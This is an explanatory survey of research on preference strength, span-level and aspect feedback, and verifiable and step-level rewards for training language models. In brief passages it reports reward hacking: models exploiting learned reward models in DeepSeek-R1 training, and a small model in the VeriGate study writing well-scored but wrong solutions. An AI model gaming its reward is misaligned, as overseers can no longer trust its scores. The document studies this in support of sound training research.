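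HelpSteer3-Preference covers more specialized work, with 40,476 comparisons in four groups. Annotators had relevant degrees for science and engineering questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency in the languages for multilingual prompts. Agreement was almost identical for general prompts (0.896), science and engineering (0.894) and code (0.897), and slightly lower for multilingual prompts (0.857). But Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, partly because they considered those pairs too subjective, so the figures can't show whether people naturally agree more about code than about writing.

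The groups also used the strength scale differently. Annotators for the general, science and code groups most often gave ratings near "better", while ratings in the multilingual group clustered around no preference. One company supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and another supplied those for the multilingual group. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained annotators to judge more or less boldly, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. If the companies were the cause, "slightly better" would mean different things in different parts of the dataset.

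Graded preferences for code can mix correctness with taste. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only whether models can identify correct answers. One trained only on the science and engineering comparisons scored 66.7%. The researchers attribute the code model's lower score to their instructions, which asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program worked.

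Results from RM-Bench support this explanation. The model trained on code was right 94.0% of the time when the better answer also had the more elaborate presentation, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer did. A strength label can't correct this problem, because an annotator may call a program "much better" because it works or because it is easier to read, and the label is the same in both cases.

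The researchers also used a reward model trained on the general, science and code comparisons to improve a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On WildBench, a set of real user requests scored by task, the largest gains were in coding (from 51.7 to 62.0) and creative requests (from 55.5 to 65.0), and the smallest was in data analysis and mathematics (from 48.2 to 52.5). This pattern is consistent with preference feedback being more useful where a good answer involves more than a correct result. However, the study can't show how much the preference strengths contributed, because all its reward models used graded preferences and none used one-bit labels.

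### Putting a price on the difference

In Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, five labelers put a price on the better answer in more than 25,000 comparisons. They said this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amounts distinguished failures from minor improvements. When one answer to a question about data structures was a full explanation and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", the labeler's standardized amount was 6.34. For two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", it was only 0.13.

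The first experiment compared pairs of models that differed only in their answers to three prompts. Labelers chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked a preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which used only the choices. The two methods picked different models in 48 of the 401 cases (12%).

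This was a simplified version of training, because the method only had to decide how much weight to give each of two existing models. A larger simulation trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, using gaps between a reward model's scores as the amounts of preference. The average reward was 50% higher than with DPO, but the same reward model had supplied the labels and graded the results. Most of the advantage came from pairs with medium or large gaps.

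The third experiment used the same kind of model, trained on the real judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the difference was substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | DPO on choices | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
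| Preferred answer, style differences | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred answer, but it did better on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style. Whitfill and Slocum consider this a success, since labelers had put higher prices on substance. It would be a good trade for medical summaries, where a false claim is worse than an awkward sentence. For wedding toasts, style is much of what the user wants, so the same trade could make the model less useful.

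The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The style percentages match six and five out of nine, so they may come from only a few pairs. On substantive differences, both models favoured the preferred answer less than half the time. The rise on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms, but the better model still lost about 94 of every 100 comparisons with GPT-4. The amounts helped this model prioritize serious errors, which a stronger model might already avoid.

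### Two ratings are not a comparison

Subtracting one answer's rating from another's may not be a reliable substitute for a graded comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak model. One group of people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The two methods produced different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

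Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, but that was about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner.

The annotators' explanations suggest that they focused on different qualities when rating answers separately than when comparing them. In one example, both answers failed to follow a complicated set of instructions for writing a puzzle. People who rated them separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, because the second broke more of the rules. But two of the three people who saw them side by side preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

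The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with an OpenAI model's, the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated each answer separately, the rating-trained model came out slightly ahead. An experiment can therefore favour a type of feedback by using the same type to grade the results.

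Ratings and comparisons matched much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. The same annotators had rated both answers just before comparing them, which would make their judgments more consistent. Comparisons still revealed differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is a reason to ask for a comparison when both answers to an open-ended request are good.

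A developer may also be able to estimate the strength of a preference without asking for it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a rater takes to choose, since quick choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method orders each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It compares times only within each rater, so a habitually slow rater doesn't seem to have weak preferences. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match plain Bradley–Terry, but the simulated response times came from formulas linking speed to strength. A real rater may also take longer because an answer is long or hard to check, which would make a strong preference on a difficult task look weak.

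## Experiments with feedback on aspects and passages of long answers

A strength label records how much better one answer is than another, but not which sentence made a summary of ibuprofen's side effects dangerous. Researchers have used feedback on parts of an answer in two main ways. Some reward the model separately at different points in its answer, while others have a model rewrite the passages readers disliked, then train on the rewritten text.

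### Rewards inside the answer

In 2023, Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They tested it mainly on long-form question answering, in which a model reads several Wikipedia passages and answers an ambiguous question in a paragraph. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that the passages contradicted or did not support; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model to detect each kind.

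Suppose the model writes, "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, so take it with food. It is safe to take with blood thinners." The relevance model scores each stretch of text between punctuation marks, the factual model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The relevance and factual models give +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they do. With Wu and colleagues' weights (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness), the model would receive rewards as follows, where c is the completeness score.

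| Point in the text | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "stomach," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| After "food." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| After "thinners." | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3c | −0.2 + 0.3c |

In general, the reward at word t is

Σ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log(P(t) / P₀(t))

Here Rₖ is the score from reward model k, and wₖ is its weight. The last term, which is not in the table, is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It compares the word's probability under the current model, P(t), with its probability under the starting model, P₀(t), and β sets the penalty's strength.

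An ordinary reward model would give a single score after "thinners", and that score would also apply to the good advice about food. Placing rewards inside the text is a practical way to address this credit assignment problem. Training credits each word mainly with the rewards that come soon after it, so the penalty falls mostly on the false claim.

Workers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or compared answers. In that time, a worker comparing answers judged all six pairs among four answers, while a worker marking errors covered only one answer and also wrote a corrected version of it.

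Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely chose exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. They also agreed on completeness for 85% of answers, but 75% of answers were incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

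Overall comparisons were hard to learn from. A reward model trained on nearly 15,000 of them predicted only 57.2% of new ones correctly. The completeness model was trained on fewer than half as many pairs and predicted 70.9% of completeness comparisons correctly, but its pairs came from the workers' corrected answers and may have been easier to predict.

Human evaluators then checked answers to 200 questions. The model trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on overall comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Its advantage in overall quality was smaller. Evaluators preferred its answer 61 times and the other model's 49 times, with 90 ties, a gap that chance could easily produce. The method reduced the faults that Wu and colleagues had defined, but there is only weak evidence that readers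 liked the answers more.

Keeping the aspects separate also means someone must decide how much each one matters. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter. The share of sentences that passed the factual reward model's check fell from 86% to 76%, apparently because the language model relied less on the source passages. When the relevance reward was removed, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers grew by three quarters. A rater who compares whole answers makes these trade-offs implicitly.

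A second experiment tests the effect of feedback location more cleanly. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, supplied the rewards. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole continuation, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score (negative if it raised the score). The sentence rewards add up to the reward for the whole text, apart from a constant, so both versions were rewarded for the same thing but at different times.

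The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. The texts had at most 48 tokens (words or word fragments), so even fairly short answers can benefit from sentence rewards. However, the same detector provided the rewards and graded the results. The experiment supports placing rewards close to the text that caused them, but it doesn't show whether people can identify that text well, because no person marked any.

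### Marked passages as instructions for a rewrite

For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), Sky CH-Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant and shop reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. One was a request for a staff training programme based on a customer's review. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was given the source document and wrote two answers to each question.

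Four annotators highlighted passages they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer in each pair. The reasons for disliking a passage included "factually wrong", "too wordy" and "feels generic or incomplete". Across 277 answers, they marked 1,303 disliked passages and only 145 liked ones. The whole procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, not much longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, probably because annotators had to read both answers closely in either case.

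The same Llama model then revised each answer, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans produced a chain of six versions, and each pair of consecutive versions became a training example with the later version as the winner. The researchers compared training on these stepwise edits with several alternatives. People and a judge model chose between the resulting models' answers, and the table converts their choices into Elo ratings.

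| Training data | Elo from people | Elo from judge model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fully rewritten answers, for imitation | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices between two original answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and version with first span fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
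| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on stepwise edits scored 169 points above the one trained on A/B choices, which on the usual Elo scale means that people would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from just over 50% to about 81%. It is wide because the human ratings come from only 263 comparisons of seven models on 40 prompts. The judge model's 2,898 comparisons gave a gap of 253 points, with a much narrower interval. Stepwise edits led full rewrites by 22 points, which could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that breaking rewrites into steps helps, though the evidence for training on rewrites is good.

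Small edits can also cause trouble in training. The pairs differ by only a few sentences, and ordinary DPO sometimes made the model degenerate badly. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four training formulas for each kind of data and kept whichever did best on separate validation prompts. They used DPO for the A/B choices and, for all the edits, a method designed for closely matched pairs.

Annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better (0.47 after correcting for chance), and hardly at all on which exact spans to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this variety as information about the range of readers' preferences rather than as active disagreement, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and one who skipped a passage might still accept another's objection to it.

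Some of the study's figures support this view. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, or roughly 80 words per span. Two people who object to the same point will rarely begin and end a highlight that long in the same places. Wu and colleagues' workers also disagreed about boundaries, but their agreement was high when the researchers measured it by sentence or part of a sentence.

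Other details count against it. Wu and colleagues' workers were looking for every error of a few set kinds and could check facts against the passages, whereas there is no similar way to check a complaint that an answer "lacks depth". The span annotators highlighted about 415 words per answer, which is not sparing, so omissions alone probably don't explain the low agreement. A direct test would be to show each annotator the others' marks and ask which ones they accept. Until someone runs it, the figures are compatible with either broad agreement or real differences in taste.

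### Separating the mark from the rewrite

The text-span study compares marked and rewritten answers with unmarked, unrevised ones, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of rewriting. A model might improve an answer just because it gets a second attempt. The study doesn't include rewrites made without the marks for comparison.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a comment on the most important shortcoming of each summary of a Reddit post. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 then rewrote the summaries with or without the comments, and people compared the rewrites with the originals.

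| Type of rewrite | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Rewrites no better than the originals would have won about 50% of the time, so a second attempt without feedback accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from a single rewrite with feedback. The comment added 4.5 points, which is close to the margin of sampling error. It had a clearer effect on content, raising the chance of fixing the main complaint by nearly 19 points. The model often did what the annotator wanted without making the summary noticeably better overall.

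The researchers then trained another GPT-3 model to imitate the best rewrites. After training on 5,000 of them, its summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after training on the unrevised summaries and 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. Part of this gain may again come from the second attempt rather than the comments, since the researchers did not train a model on rewrites made without comments.

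Pairwise comparisons were still useful. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. This did better than any of the imitation methods, but it required generating 64 summaries for every post. The reward model also helped after comments had improved the model's writing. When it picked among summaries from the model trained on rewrites, the winners beat human-written summaries 50.8% of the time.

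In 2023, only very large models could follow such comments. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, a 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama in the text-span study could revise long answers well enough to learn from its own rewrites.

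*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of rewriting from the effect of detail more fully by giving the same rewriter, Google's PaLM 2, different amounts of information. A second model, trained on errors that people had marked, supplied the location, type and severity of each fault. The researchers did no further training on the rewrites, so the results show how useful the feedback was to a model revising its own text.

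| Information given to the rewriter | Long-form questions | Summaries | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 17.6 | 28.7 | 75.3 | 83.1 |
| Request to improve the text | 19.2 | 28.8 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Presence of errors (one bit) | 21.6 | 29.1 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Overall score | 21.9 | 29.4 | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| Location, type and severity | 26.1 | 30.5 | 75.9 | 83.5 |

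Scores for questions and summaries measure overlap with a reference text, while translation scores come from a learned quality metric, so scores can be compared only within a column. Detailed feedback beat the one-bit signal by 4.5 points on questions, 1.4 on summaries and 0.2 on each translation task. Detailed feedback therefore helped more than a second attempt alone, though how much more depended on the task.

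One reason is that the error model flagged 937 of 948 answers to questions but only 407 of the 1,875 Chinese-to-English translations. Among flagged translations alone, detailed feedback added 1.2 points for Chinese to English and 0.7 for English to German. The result for questions should be read with some caution because no human evaluators checked it, and an answer can gain overlap with the reference by including more material.

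In the text-span study, the training labels for DPO and similar methods showed only that the later version was better. Readers' marks on the text helped create useful pairs, in which the preferred version fixed a fault that a reader had noticed. Fine-grained feedback can therefore be valuable even to a developer whose training method accepts only pairs.

### Translation

Translation has a long tradition of marking errors by category and severity, so it offers some of the most detailed tests. In the LLMRefine study, professional bilingual annotators preferred English-to-German rewrites based on detailed feedback to those based on a one-bit signal 34% of the time, preferred the latter 18% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. The lead over rewrites based on an overall score was smaller, at 33% to 27%. In a separate test on Chinese-to-English translations with errors, adding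 only the error location to the feedback raised the quality metric by 0.7 points, and severity and type each raised it further.

A rewriter may only need to know roughly where the errors are. Only about 30% of the characters marked by the error model were also marked by people, yet rewrites based on human marks scored just 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on average than those based on the model's marks.

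Finding the errors automatically remains difficult, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google Translate's entries in a contest for judging translations. Recording an error's location can also be complicated. In one English-to-German dataset, 21% of the marked spans were strings that occurred more than once, often punctuation or short common words, so the researchers had to add surrounding text to show which occurrence was marked. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) also reports that language models have improved less at locating translation errors than at other kinds of evaluation.

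More explanation can also make a revision worse. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models with roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records. Each model then revised its translations based on a written evaluation from one of the seven models. Average quality fell from 83.46 to 82.13 on an automatic metric.

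The researchers had another model rewrite a sample of these evaluations in a short and a long version, both with the same score, main problem and recommendation. Revisions based on the short version averaged 83.30, compared with 80.67 for the long version, and scored higher for all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. The short version still identified the errors. In one example, it named two mistranslated phrases and asked for a correction, but left out the praise and the explanation of the German wording. This suggests that the commentary around a marked error can make revisions worse, but doesn't show that marking the error does.

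Even the short feedback barely changed average quality. In a smaller test, a second attempt with no feedback scored 0.39 points higher than the original translations. The models revised every translation, including good ones. With the original evaluations, this raised scores by 3.29 points for German to Chinese, where first drafts were weak, but lowered them by 5.01 for English to Spanish. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this damage by revising only translations in which their model had detected an error. In the newer study, scores fell by 1.87 points when the rewriting model passed the evaluations through almost unchanged, so some of the harm in both versions may come from that step. All of the newer study's scores come from automatic metrics.

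Using the location of errors in training has also helped. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared a single reward per translation with a reward for every word. An automatic evaluator marked errors as minor, major or critical, and each word's reward depended on the severity of any error that contained it.

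Two professional translators saw no clear difference between rewards for each word and a single reward on 200 short texts. One gave the two methods average scores of 66.9 and 66.8 out of 100, and the other scored the single reward higher, at 57.6 to 56.1. On a newer test set with longer texts, rewards for each word scored 82.6 on average, 2.3 points more than the single reward, and the advantage grew with length. The two tests used different translation models, but the trend within the newer test agrees with the theory that location matters more in longer answers.

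The numbers assigned to each severity mattered as much as the marks. Ramos and colleagues tried several scales for English-to-French translation, and the table shows the resulting scores on a quality metric.

| Reward for a correct word and for a minor, major or critical error | Quality score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.01 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | 85.97 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
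| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |

Marks that only separated right from wrong did slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. Severity alone does not explain the difference, because the scale from −1 to −8 ranks errors in the same order as the best scale, from 8 to 1, and also gave no improvement. The 8-to-1 scale may have worked because its rewards were all positive and changed gradually. However, a measure of character overlap fell from 67.6 to 60.1 under that scale. A developer who collects severity marks still has to find a way of scoring them that suits the training method.

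### Aspect scores in general chat

Aspect ratings describe an answer's faults but don't show which passages contain them. *UltraFeedback* used GPT-4 to score 255,864 answers to varied prompts on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, then trained a reward model on the average of the four scores. The average doesn't show which aspect was weak, so the separate scores could help the reward model only by making the average more accurate.

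To test this, they trained another version on a single overall rating from GPT-4, along with the same human preference datasets. The version with aspect scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the version with overall ratings. Most of this small gap came from WebGPT, a dataset of answers that a model had researched on the web, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. On the other three datasets, the difference was at most one percentage point.

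Separate aspect scores could plausibly help with WebGPT's long, factual answers, because truthfulness and helpfulness can diverge there. But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because GPT-4 rated four answers together when it gave aspect scores but only one at a time when it gave overall ratings. Rating answers together may have made its scores more consistent, even without separate aspect scores.

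Later work gives little reason to think a strong reward model needs several aspect scores. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, the helpfulness rating alone was enough for a high score on RewardBench. But averaging the scores loses one advantage of keeping them separate. With Fine-Grained RLHF, a developer could make answers shorter or more complete by changing the weight given to each score, without collecting new feedback. This is useful when users want different things, even if separate scores don't improve accuracy on average.

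### Creative writing

An experienced writer's edit shows where the problem was and what would be better, and often implies a reason. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used expert edits to train reward models to prefer edited passages to the originals. They also used the edits to train an editing model to identify problematic spans, suggest changes and combine them into a better paragraph.

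The researchers combined five datasets of writing preferences into a benchmark and found that leading language models and reward models of the time performed close to chance on it. Their own reward models, trained on the edits, scored highest. In a separate evaluation of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, experts' judgments correlated with the reward models' scores.

This supports learning from expert edits, but it is weaker evidence for marking passages, because the reward models learned from pairs of texts, as they would have from ordinary comparisons. In each pair, a skilled person had edited one text to produce the other, so both had the same subject and differed only in craft. A preference between two separate drafts might reflect a more appealing plot as well as better prose.

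More recent work has tried to get such judgments from stronger models. The 2026 study *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* trains Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. The feedback is the written reasoning of the Claude Opus 4.1 judge described earlier. The training set has only 500 prompts, so each judgment has to be informative. This design can test whether a weaker model can learn a stronger model's taste, but it leaves out the disagreements between readers that make creative writing hard to judge, because the only expert is one AI model.

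### Length, separable faults and agreement

The tasks differ in more than length. The table compares those for which the experiments provide figures.

| Task | Length | Separable faults | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (LLMRefine, 2022 test sets) | Usually short | Detected in about 22% of translations | Not measured in the study |
| Reddit summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | Up to 48 tokens | One main shortcoming per comment | 70% on the better summary |
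| Long-form questions (Wu and colleagues) | About 65 words in a human-written answer | Detected in 99% of answers by LLMRefine | 83–92% by sentence or part of a sentence |
| Questions about documents (CH-Wang and colleagues) | About 415 highlighted words | 4.7 disliked spans per answer | Moderate on the better answer, negligible on exact spans |
| General chat (*UltraFeedback*) | About 305 tokens | Four aspects, no locations | 55–58% on the better answer, with ties |

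Long-form question answering is best suited to fine-grained feedback because nearly every answer contains a fault, people can check the facts against a source, and a model can usually correct one sentence without rewriting the others. Locating errors is less useful in short translations and summaries. Many translations have no error to mark, and a reader can often see what is wrong with a two-sentence summary from a low rating alone. Short texts can still benefit, as in the toxicity experiment, but there a detector automatically measured the effect of every sentence.

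Low agreement between readers is a bigger problem for a reward model trained to find faults in new answers than for a method that rewrites the marked passages. The reward model has to learn a standard that applies across readers, and it gets contradictory labels if one person marks an aside as padding and another enjoys it. A rewrite only has to fix the fault that one reader marked, and the result can be better for most readers even if few of them would have marked the same passage. This may be why the text-span study could improve a model despite negligible agreement on spans.

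Stories are long and can have many faults, but the faults are harder to separate. A disappointing ending may need a change to the opening, in which case a highlight on the last paragraph would mark the wrong passage. Not every open-ended task has this difficulty. In the wedding toast from the earlier example, a model could remove the one-line joke about the former boyfriend without changing the rest.

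## Questions with one correct answer

A program can often detect wrong answers on checkable tasks without human feedback. Developers now rely heavily on such checks to train models in mathematics and coding, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checks usually show only whether an answer is correct.

### Learning from an automatic check

GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems, includes one about a man called Tyrion who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out. The task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days if he goes out three times a day, and the answer is 12.

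The Chinese company DeepSeek used problems with known answers to train its model R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. (A separate reward covers formatting.) The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

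advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 solutions to the mask problem end in 12. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one solution had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions are rare.

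The reward doesn't show what went wrong. The model has to produce the alternatives itself, and the check only picks out those that worked, so the method needs many attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million checked solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often mark a return to an earlier step, became five to seven times as common.

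Recent practical advice still favours this kind of reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, used automatic checks in nearly all of its own runs. It recommends a learned reward model only when a developer can't make the task checkable.

### A bit about truth and a bit about liking

A program that marks 12 as correct on the mask problem and a user's thumbs up each provide one bit of information. The program would give the same result for every reader, so running it again would add nothing. A thumbs up records one person's reaction, and even the exact share of people who like the answer doesn't establish whether it is right.

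DeepSeek kept rule-based and preference rewards apart when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. For mathematics, code and logic, it based rewards only on rules, because it had found that language models learn to exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. For general requests, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, none of them from reasoning questions. It added the preference reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that without such precautions, the preference model's score can keep rising while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, get worse.

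An automatic check usually covers only the final answer, so it can miss mistakes in the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's solution to a word problem about masks. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two to get 12, which passes the check. That may be good enough for someone who only needs the number, but a pupil learning from the solution also needs the steps to be right.

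### Feedback on each step

Marking the first wrong step gives more than one bit of information, because it also shows where the reasoning failed. But it is still feedback about correctness, which doesn't depend on the reader's taste.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate whichever of its own 96 solutions to each problem reached the right final answer, and another to imitate complete solutions written by people. When each gave its most common answer from 96 attempts, the first was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the second on 22.3%. But human raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the first version's correct answers, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Supplying the final answers took only one to four tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for complete solutions.

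This comparison mixes the effect of step-level detail with the effect of good examples. A more controlled test kept the language model the same and changed only the reward model that chose among its 96 solutions. One reward model learned from final answers, and the other also learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. With the first reward model, 14.8% of the chosen answers were wrong, and 4.4% of the correct ones had faulty reasoning. With the second, these figures were 14.1% and 3.5%.

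The human step labels may have added so little because the first reward model had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched those labels 85% of the time, but matched labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, so they warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

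A larger OpenAI experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer benefit. It used models based on GPT-4 and harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Reward models then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The model trained on step labels chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

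The two reward models were trained on different data. The final-answer model learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that looked convincing. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large step-trained model supplying the labels in place of people. Step labels still did better at every amount of data. Having the large model judge each solution as a whole also worked better than checking the final answer, so part of the advantage came from catching right answers with bad reasoning.

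The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on any of this feedback. The study shows that step labels can train a better model for judging finished solutions, which is a weaker result than showing that they train a model to solve problems better.

How much work step-by-step feedback adds depends on whether there is an answer key. Without one, a person can reject a solution only by finding a mistake in it, so Lightman and colleagues expect that marking where the mistake is would add little work. With an answer key, a program can grade solutions with almost no human work, so nearly all the work is in labeling the steps.

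Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without people, such as the repeated restarts described earlier and proof checkers. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model trained to judge steps can be exploited like any other reward model, and proposes checking each step with a program instead. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives one reward for the final answer and further rewards for each line of reasoning, based partly on whether its proof is valid.

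### When every attempt fails

With a yes-or-no check, GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if all 16 solutions are wrong, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. All 16 fail 44% of the time if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 85% of the time if the chance is 1%.

Models often fail every attempt at a hard problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that every attempt by a 7-billion-parameter model failed on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in a harder collection. Training on the data once lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

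The VeriGate method uses the final-answer check when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. If all of them fail, a second model scores each step. A step's total is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Training favours steps whose totals are above the average for that problem. In principle, the model can then learn from a failed solution that began well.

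Agrawal and colleagues trained two small models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the average of the six accuracy scores.

| Reward used in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only, combined into one reward | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Step scores only, applied step by step | 21.7% | Not reported |
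| Final-answer check, with step scores if all attempts fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The step scores added 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's summary gives improvements of about 20% and 12%, but those figures average the relative gains on each test, so a small change in a low score has a large effect. On AIME, the larger model rose from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50% from solving one more problem out of 30. A corrected version of GRPO without step scores reached 26.6% with the smaller model, more than halfway to VeriGate's result.

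Using step scores as the whole reward was much worse for the smaller model. The model learned to write orderly, numbered solutions that scored well but were often wrong. Its solutions averaged 0.51 on the step scorer used in training but only 0.03 on an independent scorer. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement carried over better to a scorer it hadn't trained with. Both models still answered fewer than 2% of the problems in that comparison correctly.

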